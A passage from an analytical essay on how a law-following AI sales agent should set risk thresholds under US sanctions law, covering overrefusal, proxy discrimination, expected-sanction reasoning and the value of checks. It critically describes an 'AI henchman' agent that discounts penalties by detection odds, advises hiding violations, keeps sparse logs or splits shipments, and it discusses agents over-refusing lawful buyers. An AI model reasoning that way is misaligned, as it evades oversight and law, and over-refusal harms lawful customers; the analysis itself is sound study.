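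*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also warns that absolute compliance could be socially undesirable even if it became feasible, because most laws are written with only partial enforcement in mind. Kolt fears that if AI agents enforced the law and penalised even the most minor infractions, people could no longer resist unjust laws through civil disobedience, and reform would become harder.

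This is a good argument against a low threshold for speeding laws, but a weaker one for sanctions, since Congress presumably did not mean to let some blocked companies get their pumps. Still, OFAC can soften a strict rule by choosing to take no action, and an agent that treats every possible violation as intolerable removes that leniency.

When the facts are uncertain, a low threshold can also be harsher than perfect enforcement, which would penalise only real violations. An agent with a 2 percent threshold refuses a sale that has a 3 percent chance of being illegal, even though 97 out of 100 such sales would be lawful.

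### Whose gains and losses count

The 2 percent figure is based only on the manufacturer's profits and penalties. An agent that sets its threshold this way may not be law-following. It reasons like an "AI henchman", which O'Keefe and colleagues compare to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws to avoid getting caught with the drugs.

The objection is strongest when breaking the law is profitable. L was $196,000 because the manufacturer's $4,000 profit from the unlawful sale offset part of the violation's $200,000 cost. Suppose a blocked buyer instead offers a price that yields $250,000 of profit. The manufacturer would come out $50,000 ahead, making L negative, and shipping would beat refusing even if the agent were certain that the buyer was blocked. Elkan treats cost figures of this kind as unreasonable, because a correct decision should never cost more than a mistake. A law-following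 agent can avoid the problem by ignoring any gain from an unlawful act. In the original example, this raises L to $200,000 and lowers the threshold only slightly, from 2 percent to 1.96 percent.

The threshold also depends on which principal the agent serves. Suppose the sales manager, who is the user, would earn a $400 commission on the sale but lose $1,600 in bonuses if it proved unlawful. An agent that weighed only the manager's interests would stop at a 20 percent chance that the sale was unlawful, while the manufacturer that deployed it would want it to stop at 2 percent. The agent should use the manufacturer's threshold here, because the manufacturer pays the penalty.

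The agent's decision also affects people outside the company. If the pumps reach a blocked company, this harms the people the sanctions are meant to protect, and that public harm belongs in L. If the agent wrongly refuses a lawful buyer, the buyer loses money, perhaps because its plant stands idle while it finds another supplier. That loss belongs in B, because shipping avoids it. The table shows what happens with two invented figures, a public harm of $200,000 and a loss of $6,000 to a wrongly refused buyer.

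| Losses counted | B | L | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The manufacturer's only | $4,000 | $196,000 | 2.0% |
| The manufacturer's and the public's | $4,000 | $396,000 | 1.0% |
| The manufacturer's and the lawful buyer's | $10,000 | $196,000 | 4.9% |
| All three | $10,000 | $396,000 | 2.5% |

Counting everyone's losses returns the threshold almost to its original value, but only because of the numbers chosen. The manufacturer bears the public's harm through penalties, which may be larger or smaller than the harm. It bears almost none of the lawful buyer's loss from a refusal, though it does lose the sale. So an agent that follows its deployer's incentives will probably refuse too often where penalties are high.

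Refusing can also be dangerous. Participants at the Cambridge workshop discussed how an autonomous weapon that is too cautious about the laws of war might refuse to engage a lawful target and so endanger the soldiers relying on it. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues also note that developers already have to avoid both "overrefusal" and "underrefusal", and that how well they do this for illegal requests may determine whether people accept law-following AI as a reasonable constraint.

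### What happens when refusing is cheap

Companies count their violations but seldom count the lawful customers they turn away, and that uncounted number can be large, as a simulation in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) shows. A planning agent had to make amends whenever its sensors indicated that a cube had been in a forbidden cell. For one version of the agent this happened 129 times, and 68 of those were sensor errors, so more than half of the amends were for violations that never occurred. The paper notes that no compliance metric records these unnecessary amends.

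Banks provide evidence from real customers. A bank that handles criminal money faces penalties and heavy supervision, while a small account earns it very little. If an account brings in $200 a year and a money-laundering case would cost $1 million, the threshold for dropping the customer is a risk of about 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. A bank can rarely be that sure of anyone in a risky line of business, so it may drop every customer in it, which is usually called "derisking".

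The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, surveyed banks in 2018 about derisking, including along the border with Mexico. It estimated that 80 percent of banks in the border region had terminated accounts because of money-laundering risk, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. The same estimated share had limited or not offered accounts to customers they considered high-risk, because those customers drew heightened regulatory oversight. GAO's *Banking at the Border* (2018) lists cash-intensive small businesses among the business customers that banks most commonly dropped. According to CUNA's *MSBs and financial inclusion*, the survey covered 406 institutions nationwide, 115 of them in the region.

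These are percentages of banks, so we can't tell from them how many customers lost accounts or how many of those had done nothing wrong. Some closures were surely justified. GAO found that the region's money-laundering risk was high, with a lot of cash, cross-border payments and foreign account holders, and it said only that the banks' behaviour "could indicate derisking". The survey also asked about money-laundering rules, not sanctions. It does support the claim that legal risk can lead firms to avoid whole categories of people. The extra oversight that banks gave as their reason costs money whether or not the customer is a criminal, so it reduces B. If B falls below zero, the bank will refuse at any value of p.

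A raw count of more recent account closures can't measure the harm done by legal caution, because the closures have several causes. Berry (2026) reports in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost accounts in recent months, and that experts attribute this to banks' response to federal immigration policy. CBS News reports in *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* that a US banking regulator has accused nine of the largest banks of dropping customers over their political or religious views.

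An AI sales agent could refuse in the same pattern, and more consistently. A human clerk may make an exception for a customer who explains in person, but an agent that applies one low threshold to every order will, like every copy of it, make the same mistake about the same kind of buyer each time.

### What evidence may count towards p

Suppose 3 percent of the buyers from a certain country are blocked. An agent that knows only a buyer's country will put p at 3 percent, which is above the 2 percent threshold, and refuse. It will refuse every buyer from that country, including the 97 percent who are lawful, even though its estimate and arithmetic are correct.

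That can be illegal in itself. The workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues describe an agent that learns in training, without being told to, to use a stand-in for a legally protected characteristic in deciding whether to refuse. Their example is a model that has learned that men commit more violent crime than women, and so denies a man a request that it would grant a woman. They see a particular risk under laws that can prohibit a rule for its effects as well as its purpose, which Americans call "disparate impact" and Europeans "indirect discrimination". For the sales agent, the stand-in might be a surname or the language of an email. Whether such laws protect a foreign company buying pumps depends on the jurisdiction. The danger is more obvious when an agent opens bank accounts or screens tenants.

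Removing nationality from the data would not be enough to prevent unlawful discrimination. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses systems that treat a case differently when the model's prediction is uncertain. It argues that an uncertainty threshold can discriminate unlawfully under the UK's Equality Act 2010 even if it is the same for everyone. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are under-represented in the data. In one example, a lender's system withholds predictions that are too uncertain, and a loan officer decides without them. Applicants with thin credit histories then wait longer, and the decision depends more on which officer they get, even if they are as creditworthy as other applicants. Sargeant and colleagues consider it legally safer to show the officer the prediction with a warning, though they are unsure whether that leads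 to better decisions.

Their argument is a legal analysis of hypothetical systems, and their threshold measures uncertainty, which is greatest at 50 percent, while the sales agent's measures risk. But the same mechanism applies to the sales agent. If a country publishes no ownership register, the agent can't lower p to 0.5 percent for honest companies there, as it can elsewhere, and p may stay at 3 percent for all of them. An agent that refuses these companies outright treats them worse than the lender treats its uncertain applicants, who get a decision from a person.

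Sargeant and colleagues add that a model can be accurate overall but wrong about particular groups. The agent's 3 percent estimate might really be 1 percent for buyers of one nationality and 5 percent for another. With a threshold of 2 percent, the agent would wrongly refuse to sell to the first group, and the overall figures would not reveal the error.

A sensible policy would base p on evidence about the particular buyer, such as its shareholders, its directors' other companies, its bank and the address where the pumps are going. It would have to allow some use of geography, because some sanctions programmes restrict trade with a whole territory, which makes the destination part of the prohibited fact. A director's birthplace or surname is different, because it bears on ownership only through a generalisation about other people. If the agent ignores that generalisation, it will sometimes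 ship to a blocked buyer that it would otherwise have caught, and under strict liability the manufacturer is liable for the mistake.

The manufacturer can look for discrimination by comparing how often the agent refuses lawful buyers of different nationalities. To do that, the manufacturer has to investigate some of the buyers the agent refused, because a refused order leaves no record of whether the refusal was right.

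## Using the expected sanction to measure what is at stake

To compute the threshold B / (B + L), we need a figure for L, the loss from an unlawful sale, which we have so far assumed to be $196,000. An agent could instead use the expected sanction, which is the penalty for a violation multiplied by the probability of incurring it. The agent then doesn't have to judge how much harm a sale would do, because a legislature or regulator has already set the penalty. But the agent also becomes less careful whenever it thinks it is unlikely to be caught.

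### Becker's model of the offender

The economist Gary Becker worked out the idea in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker treated a would-be offender like anyone else who makes a choice under risk. Suppose an offence brings in an income of Y, the penalty is f, and the chance of having to pay it is q. The offender's expected utility is

q × U(Y − f) + (1 − q) × U(Y)

where U is the value the person puts on a given sum of money. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − q × f, and the person offends if that is more than they could get by staying within the law. A 5 percent chance of paying $196,000 deters such a person exactly as much as a certain fine of $9,800. Catching people is expensive and raising a fine is cheap, so the model gives governments a reason to prefer large fines that they impose rarely.

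Becker used the model to explain crime and to advise governments on how to respond to it. Using it as a decision rule for an agent goes further and requires one change. Becker's offender knows that the act is an offence, but the sales agent is unsure both whether the buyer is blocked (probability p) and whether the manufacturer will pay a penalty if it is (probability q). With p at 10 percent and q at 5 percent, the manufacturer pays a penalty for one shipment in 200. In the threshold formula, L therefore becomes q times the penalty.

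### The Treasury's penalty schedule

For the pumps, the agent can look up the penalty. OFAC's Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines (31 CFR part 501, appendix A) explain how the office calculates civil penalties. The office starts with a base amount that depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company itself reported the violation.

| | The company disclosed it | OFAC learned of it another way |
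| --- | --- | --- |
| Not egregious | Half the value of the transaction, up to $188,850 | The "applicable schedule amount", up to $377,700 |
| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum | The statutory maximum |

*Export and Sanctions Penalties Increased*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, sets out the rules for companies that disclose their violations, though it uses older dollar caps. OFAC's *Amendment of Applicable Schedule Amount* (2022) covers ordinary cases that the company did not disclose. The schedule rounds the transaction's value up in steps. For example, a sale worth at least $50,000 but less than $100,000 has a schedule amount of $100,000.

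The statutory maximum depends on which statute authorises the sanctions programme. Most modern programmes fall under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, where the maximum is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC set the dollar figure in January 2025 and would normally have raised it with inflation in 2026, but a government shutdown stopped the statistics bureau from producing the price data for October 2025. The White House budget director therefore told agencies to keep using the 2025 levels (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

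Suppose the pumps sell for $80,000, of which $4,000 is profit. The next table sets L equal to the base penalty, assumes that OFAC is certain to impose it, and ignores any profit from an unlawful sale.

| Kind of case | Base penalty | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not egregious, disclosed | $40,000 | 9.1% |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | $100,000 | 3.8% |
| Egregious, disclosed | $188,850 | 2.1% |
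| Egregious, not disclosed | $377,700 | 1.0% |

So the schedule alone gives thresholds that differ by a factor of almost nine for the same pumps and the same buyer.

Whether a case is egregious depends mainly on whether the company broke the law wilfully or recklessly and whether it was aware of the conduct, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles. The manufacturer's state of mind therefore greatly affects the size of the penalty, even though it is irrelevant to liability. If an agent writes in its log that the buyer is 25 percent likely to be blocked, and ships anyway because the expected penalty is low, the log is evidence of recklessness. The base penalty may then be $377,700 instead of $100,000, in which case the agent underestimated the expected penalty when it decided to ship.

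A compliance programme (a company's own system for screening customers, training staff and auditing the results) can lower the penalty in two ways. First, OFAC considers the programme when it adjusts the base amount. The guidelines set no fixed percentage for this, although they say a first violation generally earns a reduction of up to 25 percent. Second, OFAC's *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* (2019) says an effective programme may count when the office decides whether a case is egregious. This could lower the penalty much more, since the base amount for the pumps in an undisclosed case is $277,700 higher if the case is egregious.

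Self-disclosure cuts the base penalty by at least half compared with a similar unreported case, which OFAC describes as an incentive to come forward, but it also makes detection certain. If the manufacturer discovers after the sale that the buyer was blocked, it can report the sale and face a base penalty of $40,000, or say nothing and face $100,000 if caught. Silence carries the lower expected penalty unless the chance of being caught exceeds 40 percent. At a 5 percent chance, the expected penalty for silence is $5,000, or $18,885 if hiding the violation made the case egregious. An agent that minimised the expected sanction would therefore advise the manufacturer not to report the sale.

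### Discounting for the chance of being caught

The same discount changes the decision to ship. Suppose all of the $196,000 is penalty and the agent again gives no credit for profit from an unlawful sale.

| Chance of paying the penalty if the buyer is blocked | L | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $196,000 | 2.0% |
| 50% | $98,000 | 3.9% |
| 20% | $39,200 | 9.3% |
| 5% | $9,800 | 29.0% |
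| 1% | $1,960 | 67.1% |

At a 5 percent chance of being caught, the agent ships to any buyer that is less than about 29 percent likely to be blocked. If it gives each of 100 buyers a 25 percent chance of being blocked, it supplies all of them, and about 25 blocked companies get pumps. The manufacturer still profits, because it earns $300,000 from the lawful sales and pays $245,000 in penalties on average. If the agent also counted the profit on the unlawful sales, its threshold would rise to about 41 percent. When the chance of being caught falls below about 2 percent, the agent ships to buyers that are more likely than not to be blocked, which even the belief-based rule would forbid.

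The discount is largest where sanctions are easiest to evade. A chain of shell companies that hides a buyer's owner from the agent probably hides the owner from OFAC too. The agent's suspicion ought to make it more careful, but the low chance of detection reduces the expected sanction and gives it less reason to be. An agent dealing with the Potanin foundations, for example, could reason that the structure looks suspicious but also makes a violation hard to prove.

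The agent also gains from making detection less likely. Cutting the chance from 5 percent to 1 percent saves the manufacturer an average of $7,840 on each sale to a blocked buyer, nearly twice its profit on the sale. Keeping less detailed logs or splitting an order into smaller shipments could therefore be worth more to the manufacturer than the sale. If the agent can affect q, minimising the expected sanction would lead it to take such steps without being instructed to.

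### The bad man and the henchman

Legal philosophers have argued about this way of looking at law for more than a century. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, told law students to look at the law as a "bad man" does if they wanted to see what it is, apart from morality. The bad man doesn't care about right and wrong, but he wants to avoid prison and fines, so he wants to know what the courts will do to him. For Holmes, a legal duty was in effect a prediction that a person who does certain things will suffer certain consequences.

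Holmes used the bad man's viewpoint to think clearly about law and was not recommending the bad man's character. An agent that sets L equal to the expected sanction adopts that viewpoint as its policy. If it expects no sanction for a violation, L is zero, and it ships to any buyer with some chance of being lawful.

Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a prediction of punishment leaves out the internal point of view, from which a rule is itself a reason to act and a ground for criticising those who break it. A judge who fines a smuggler gives the breach of the rule as the reason for the fine and isn't predicting that the smuggler will be fined. Hart also asked why legal theory should concentrate on the bad man and neglect the "puzzled man", who would do what the law requires if told what that is. The sales agent is in a similar position, except that it is unsure who owns the buyer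 rather than what the law requires. If it accepts the rule, a low chance of detection by OFAC doesn't help it settle this, because that chance has no bearing on whether the buyer is blocked.

O'Keefe and colleagues draw the same contrast when they distinguish law-following agents from AI henchmen. They accept that liability gives a henchman some reason to behave, especially where violations are easy to detect and to trace to its principal. But they point out that people obey the law partly out of respect for it, and that an agent moved only by fear of penalties may break the law more readily than a person would. They also think there may by default be a market for henchmen, since a principal who wants results may prefer an agent that won't refuse.

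Stronger enforcement can correct an agent that decides by expected sanctions, but only in some settings. On Becker's model, if such an agent ships too often, the government can raise the fine or catch more violators until the agent stops. But O'Keefe and colleagues are most worried about government work, where immunity often protects both officials and the state from being held accountable for unlawful acts. Raising the fine has no effect when immunity means nobody has to pay it. An agent that relied on expected sanctions would therefore be least careful in the jobs where a violation could do the most damage.

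### Using the full penalty

The simplest fix is to stop discounting L for the chance of being caught. The agent sets L at the full $196,000, and its threshold stays at 2 percent. It then gains nothing from a shell company's secrecy or a sparse log, and it no longer has to estimate q, which few companies could estimate well.

Becker's analysis provides the main argument against using the full penalty. If a government catches only one violator in twenty, it may set the fine at twenty times the harm. A $196,000 penalty would then reflect a harm of $9,800, and multiplying the penalty by the chance of being caught would recover that figure. An agent that used the full penalty would refuse a buyer with a 10 percent chance of being blocked, though the sale would produce an expected benefit of $3,600 and an expected harm of only $980.

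This objection is serious wherever penalties work that way, but it doesn't fit the Treasury schedule well. The base amount depends on the value of the sale, the seller's conduct and whether the seller disclosed the violation. OFAC doesn't raise it for violations that are harder to detect. The reduction for disclosure is the closest thing to such an adjustment, because OFAC is certain to learn of a disclosed violation. But halving the penalty for disclosed violations would exactly offset a 50 percent chance of detecting undisclosed ones, far above the 5 percent in the example.

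If the agent discounts the penalty for the chance of detection, the manufacturer can also get it to approve riskier sales by making violations harder to detect. Using the full penalty may overstate the harm and make the agent refuse too many lawful buyers, but the manufacturer will notice the lost sales and can ask for a higher threshold for refusal. The full penalty therefore seems the better starting point for an agent that is supposed to follow the law even when its principal would rather it didn't.

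Even the full penalty is an incomplete measure of what is at stake. The agent must also keep ignoring gains from unlawful sales, and the full penalty may itself be tiny. The grocery president in *Park* paid a $250 fine over rodents in a food warehouse. Set against a $4,000 profit, that fine gives a threshold of 94 percent.

### Is a strict-liability penalty a price?

Whether an agent may treat a penalty as an ordinary business expense depends partly on whether the penalty is a price or a sanction. *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), by the law and economics scholar Robert Cooter, defines a price as money that a person must pay to do something permitted, and a sanction as a detriment that the law imposes for doing something forbidden. People facing a price can decide how much of the activity is worth paying for. A sanction makes a person's losses jump at the line between lawful and unlawful conduct,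 so that almost everyone stays on the lawful side.

Cooter therefore advises lawmakers to set a price when they can measure the harm an activity does but don't know how much of the activity is best. He advises a sanction when they know what conduct they want but can't measure the harm of departing from it.

Strict liability in accident law is usually a price. A company that blasts rock pays for the damage it causes however careful it was, but the law lets it go on blasting. A strict sanctions penalty also requires no fault, but it isn't a price, because the law forbids the sale to the blocked buyer and paying the penalty doesn't make it lawful. A manufacturer that budgeted $100,000 for each such sale would be breaking the law wilfully, which could mean a higher civil penalty and a criminal charge. To get permission, it has to apply for a licence. The cost also jumps at the line between lawful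 and unlawful sales, as Cooter would expect. If blocked persons own 49 percent of the buyer, the $80,000 sale carries no penalty under the 50 Percent Rule, but if they own 50 percent, the base penalty for an undisclosed, ordinary violation is $100,000.

Still, when a seller makes an honest mistake, the penalty can be seen partly as a charge for selling in risky markets. Exporting to unfamiliar buyers is lawful, every exporter will sometimes be deceived, and a company that reports its mistake starts from a base penalty of half the value of the sale. This supports letting an agent take some risk, which a threshold above zero allows.

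Treating the penalty as a price doesn't justify discounting it by the chance of detection, though. A driver who enters a city's congestion zone owes the whole charge even when the cameras are broken. Someone who multiplies a price by the chance of being made to pay it is dodging the price. An agent that respects the law should therefore use the full amount, whether we call the penalty a price or a sanction.

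### Keeping a distance from the prohibited act

In *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law* (1985), the judge and economist Richard Posner argued that strict liability can be useful because, when a mistake is no excuse, people keep well away from the forbidden act to avoid committing it by accident. One of his examples was sex with a person below the age of consent. If a reasonable mistake about age is no defence, adults have a reason to avoid anyone who might be too young, and society loses little when they do.

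The same argument applies to the pumps. Suppose blocked persons hold 45 percent of a buyer. The sale is lawful if they are the only blocked owners, but it would be a violation if another blocked person had a hidden 5 percent stake. A strictly liable exporter therefore has a reason to turn the buyer away even if it knows of no such shareholder. OFAC seems to want exporters to avoid some of these lawful sales, since its 2014 guidance on the 50 Percent Rule urges caution with companies in which blocked persons own a significant minority stake.

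The objection is that lawful acts close to the prohibited ones may be valuable. Posner accepted that heavy penalties can deter lawful conduct, so the argument is strongest where that conduct is worth little. Exports are worth a lot to both buyer and seller. If the agent turns away 100 buyers that are each 25 percent likely to be blocked, it prevents 25 violations and gives up 75 lawful sales, or $12,000 of lawful profit per violation prevented. If it turns away 100 buyers at 5 percent, it prevents five violations and gives up 95 lawful sales, or $76,000 per violation. Turning away the first group is easy to justify under a law that protects against serious harm. Turning away the second is harder to justify, and the figures don't include what the lawful buyers lose.

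Discounting the penalty by the chance of being caught changes this too. An agent that counts the full penalty turns away both groups, but at a 5 percent chance of being caught it serves both. The distance that Posner had in mind then almost disappears, because strict liability makes people cautious only to the extent that they take the penalty seriously.

### Who pays

In Becker's model, the offender pays his own fine. An AI agent has nothing to pay with, so a penalty can influence it only through a person or company that pays and has some control over the agent's behavior.

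In the UK, the consumer law regulator puts that burden on the business that uses the agent. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells firms that they are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A firm that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

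This arrangement gives the business a reason to care how its agent sets L. The supplier has a weaker reason, unless the business can recover its losses from the supplier under their contract. If the supplier chooses the threshold and markets the agent as refusing few orders, it can make the agent take more risks while others bear the losses. The CMA tells businesses that buy an agent to check that the supplier has taken appropriate steps to train it to comply, and to monitor it in use.

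The question is harder for agents that work for individuals, because the CMA's guidance is addressed to businesses. On 30 October 2026 four UK regulators published a joint statement on these personal AI agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which coordinates their work. The four are the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, the data-protection regulator and the communications regulator, Ofcom. According to DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement outlines how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to such agents. The regulators are thus starting from law written for people and companies, under which somebody other than the agent has to pay.

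### When the penalty is a poor guide to the harm

Even when the right party pays, the penalty may be a poor measure of the damage a violation does. In 2025, OFAC set maximum penalties of $377,700 under the emergency powers act, $1,876,699 under the statute on foreign drug kingpins, and $17,062 under the one on conflict diamonds. Selling the same pumps could therefore carry a maximum penalty five times as high if the buyer's hidden owner were a drug trafficker blocked under the kingpin statute. Congress fixed these amounts in different statutes at different times, and nothing suggests that it judged one harm to be five times the other, though a trafficker may well be a more dangerous customer than some other blocked persons.

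Penalties also vary for reasons unrelated to the victim. Under the Treasury schedule, a sale worth $49,999 has a schedule amount of $50,000, and one more dollar doubles it. Reporting a violation can lower the penalty, but it doesn't change how much harm the sale did. In British consumer law, the maximum fine for a misleading statement is £1 million for a firm with a turnover of £10 million and £1 billion for a firm with a turnover of £10 billion, even if the same number of customers read it. A larger fine may be necessary to get a large firm's attention, but it would be wrong for an agent to conclude that the larger firm's customers suffered more.

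The purpose of the goods can matter more than any of this. Pumps for a town's water supply and pumps for cooling a weapons plant have the same base penalty if they cost the same. OFAC can consider the harm to the sanctions programme afterwards, but an agent that has only the matrix will treat the two orders alike.

A better rule would set L to the full penalty or a separate estimate of the harm, whichever is larger. The agent would then use the estimate in cases like the weapons plant and the rats in the warehouse, where the penalty is too low. A user also couldn't push L below the penalty by persuading the agent that the harm is small. But the agent would refuse too often where a legislature has set the penalty far above the harm, so compliance staff would have to identify those laws and manually give them a higher threshold.

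## When a check is worth more than acting or refusing

So far the sales agent has had to either ship or refuse. Usually it can also find out more about the buyer first, by pulling the company register, tracing the shareholders or asking a colleague who knows the customer. Each check takes time or money, so the agent has to decide whether it is worth doing before knowing what it will show.

### What information is worth

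The decision analyst Ronald Howard worked out how to price an answer in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Information is worth whatever it adds to the expected value of the decision:

value of information = (expected value of the best decision after the result) − (expected value of the best decision now)

Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. By Howard's figures, learning the rival bid in advance was worth 27 times as much as learning the costs. Both affected the company's profit, but the rival bid made far more difference to what the company should bid. Information is worth nothing if no possible answer would change the decision.

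In the pump example, a lawful sale gains $4,000 (B), an unlawful one loses $196,000 (L), and the agent should ship without further evidence only if the probability p that the sale is prohibited is below 2 percent. Suppose p is 5 percent. Without a check, the best decision is to refuse, which is worth $0. If the agent could learn for certain who owned the buyer, it would ship in 95 cases out of 100 and gain $4,000 each time. That averages $3,800 across all 100 cases, so no check on this buyer can be worth more than that.

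Without a check, the agent would ship at p = 1 percent and gain $2,000 on average. Certainty would raise the average gain to $3,960, so it is worth $1,960. Certainty is worth the most, $3,920, at p = 2 percent, where shipping and refusing have the same average payoff.

### The three zones

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose an ownership check costs $50, catches 90 percent of prohibited buyers and wrongly flags 5 percent of lawful ones. The agent refuses to ship if the check flags the buyer and ships otherwise.

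| Buyer | Result | Probability | What the agent does | Gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful | Clear | (1 − p) × 95% | Ships | +$4,000 |
| Lawful | Flagged | (1 − p) × 5% | Refuses | $0 |
| Prohibited | Clear | p × 10% | Ships | −$196,000 |
| Prohibited | Flagged | p × 90% | Refuses | $0 |

Multiplying each gain or loss by its probability and subtracting the fee gives the expected value of checking:

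0.95 × 4,000 × (1 − p) − 0.10 × 196,000 × p − 50

= 3,800 − 3,800p − 19,600p − 50

= 3,750 − 23,400p

Shipping without a check is worth 4,000 × (1 − p) − 196,000p, which is 4,000 − 200,000p. Refusing is worth zero.

The agent should ship unchecked when shipping is worth more than checking:

4,000 − 200,000p > 3,750 − 23,400p

250 > 176,600p

p < 0.14%

It should refuse without checking when checking is worth less than nothing:

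3,750 − 23,400p < 0

p > 16.0%

Between about 0.14 percent and about 16 percent, it should check. The next table gives the value of each option at several probabilities.

| p | Ship now | Check first | Refuse | Best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $3,800 | $3,727 | $0 | Ship |
| 1% | $2,000 | $3,516 | $0 | Check |
| 5% | −$6,000 | $2,580 | $0 | Check |
| 10% | −$16,000 | $1,410 | $0 | Check |
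| 20% | −$36,000 | −$930 | $0 | Refuse |

With a check available, the agent can serve most of the lawful buyers whose p is between 2 and 16 percent, a group it used to refuse. It now checks buyers whose p is between 0.14 and 2 percent, whom it used to ship to without checking. After the check, it still compares p with the 2 percent threshold.

The $250 in the first calculation is the average cost of checking a lawful buyer. The fee is $50, and the other $200 is profit the agent gives up because the check wrongly flags one lawful buyer in twenty.

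### A buyer at 5 percent

Among 10,000 orders like the one with a 5 percent risk, 500 would come from prohibited buyers. The check would flag 450 of those and miss 50. It would clear 9,025 of the 9,500 lawful orders and wrongly flag the other 475.

Of the 9,075 orders that come back clear, 50 are prohibited, so a clear result lowers p from 5 percent to about 0.55 percent. That is below 2 percent, so the agent ships. Of the 925 flagged orders, 450 are prohibited, so a flag raises p to about 49 percent, and the agent refuses the order. The lawful sales bring in $36.1 million, the 50 missed violations cost $9.8 million and the checks cost $500,000. That leaves $25.8 million, or $2,580 per order.

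A buyer flagged by a fairly accurate check is still slightly more likely to be lawful than prohibited. Lawful buyers outnumber prohibited ones by nineteen to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces about as many flags as correctly flagging most of the prohibited buyers.

An agent that follows the belief-based rule refuses only what is more likely illegal than not, so it would ship even to the flagged buyers and lose an average of about $93,000 on each. It would also have no reason to spend $50 on the check, because it would ship whether the probability of illegality was 5 percent (before the check), 0.55 percent (after a clear result) or 49 percent (after a flag).

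### When a check cannot help

A check is useful only if one result would lead the agent to ship and the other would lead it to refuse. Even if it were free, the $50 check would be useless when p starts below about 0.11 percent or above about 16.2 percent. In the first case, a flag doesn't raise p to 2 percent, so the agent would ship regardless. In the second, a clear result doesn't bring p down to 2 percent, so the agent would refuse regardless.

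A less accurate check is useful over a much narrower range of p. Suppose the agent runs a quick web search that catches 30 percent of prohibited buyers and wrongly flags 20 percent of lawful ones. At p = 5 percent, a clear result lowers p only to 4.4 percent, so the agent should refuse whatever the search finds. If it shipped whenever the result was clear, it would lose about $3,900 per order. If the search costs $50, it is worth running only when p is between about 1.4 and 2.2 percent.

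The fee matters less than one might expect. These are the zones for the original check at different prices:

| Fee | Ship unchecked below | Refuse unchecked above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 0.11% | 16.2% |
| $50 | 0.14% | 16.0% |
| $500 | 0.40% | 14.1% |
| $2,000 | 1.2% | 7.7% |
| More than $3,332 | 2% | 2% |

In the last row the middle zone has disappeared, and the agent is back to shipping or refusing.

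Delay counts less against a check when the alternative is refusing, because refusing loses the sale anyway. Suppose a check takes a week and 30 percent of buyers, lawful or not, go elsewhere. At p = 5 percent the check is still worth about $1,800, while refusing is worth nothing. The comparison with shipping at once is closer. At p = 1 percent, immediate shipment is worth $2,000, and the agent should skip the check if more than about 42 percent of buyers would leave. A result that arrives after the pumps have shipped cannot change the decision. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) takes the same point from Kaplow's work on the accuracy of courts, that people cannot reduce a risk they learn about only afterwards.

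Forgery is worse than any of these, because the agent may not notice that the check has stopped working. Suppose the check reads a shareholder register that the buyer supplies. Its 90 percent success rate came from ordinary companies, but prohibited buyers learn what the agent asks for and forge clean registers, so the check catches only 10 percent of them. At p = 5 percent, the agent puts the risk after a clear result at 0.55 percent, when it is actually about 4.7 percent. It ships and loses an average of $5,260 per order, whereas without the check it would have refused and lost nothing.

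The agent should therefore judge a check by how well it catches people trying to get past it. By this measure, documents from the buyer are weak evidence. A government register is better, although companies often supply its contents. A bank that has its own reasons to know the owners may be better still.

### After a flag

A flagged buyer in the 5 percent example is still slightly more likely to be lawful than not, but a second check of the same quality isn't enough on its own to justify the sale. If it reads the same register, it will repeat the first check's mistakes. Even if it is independent, a clear result after the flag only lowers p to about 9 percent, well above 2 percent.

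The second check has to be much better than the first. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of lawful buyers, it has to catch about 98 percent of prohibited ones for a clear result to bring p below the threshold. Suppose an investigator charges $300 and catches 99 percent of prohibited buyers. A clear report then lowers p from 49 percent to about 1 percent, and the report is worth about $700 on average after the fee. Over 10,000 orders, investigating the 925 flagged buyers would add about $645,000.

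The agent could also plan for several ordinary checks in a row. A flag followed by two clear results brings p down to about 1 percent, so if three independent $50 checks exist, it is worth starting the second one after a flag. If the first result is clear instead, p is 0.55 percent, which is still inside the zone for checking, so a second independent check would add about $720 in value. The three zones above assume that only one check is available. Truly independent checks on a foreign company are probably scarce, since many databases copy the same filings.

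Asking a person is also a check, and the agent can value it the same way. A compliance officer who has visited the buyer's factory may know things that aren't in any register. But an officer who only reads the same file and says "go ahead" has not changed the probability that the buyer is blocked, and under strict liability that approval doesn't make the sale any more lawful. An agent that escalates an order should ask for evidence as well as permission, and record which it received.

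A person may also have options that the agent lacks. The officer can apply to OFAC for a licence or ask the buyer's bank to confirm who the buyer's shareholders are. These options can justify escalation even when the officer knows no more than the agent does.

The agent's question should go to someone in compliance, because the sales manager who earns a commission on the order has a reason to read the evidence favorably. Running the $50 check first also reduces the number of questions. If the agent escalates every buyer above 2 percent, staff must review all 10,000 orders in the example, but if it escalates only the orders that the check flags, they review 925.

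### Asking about the law

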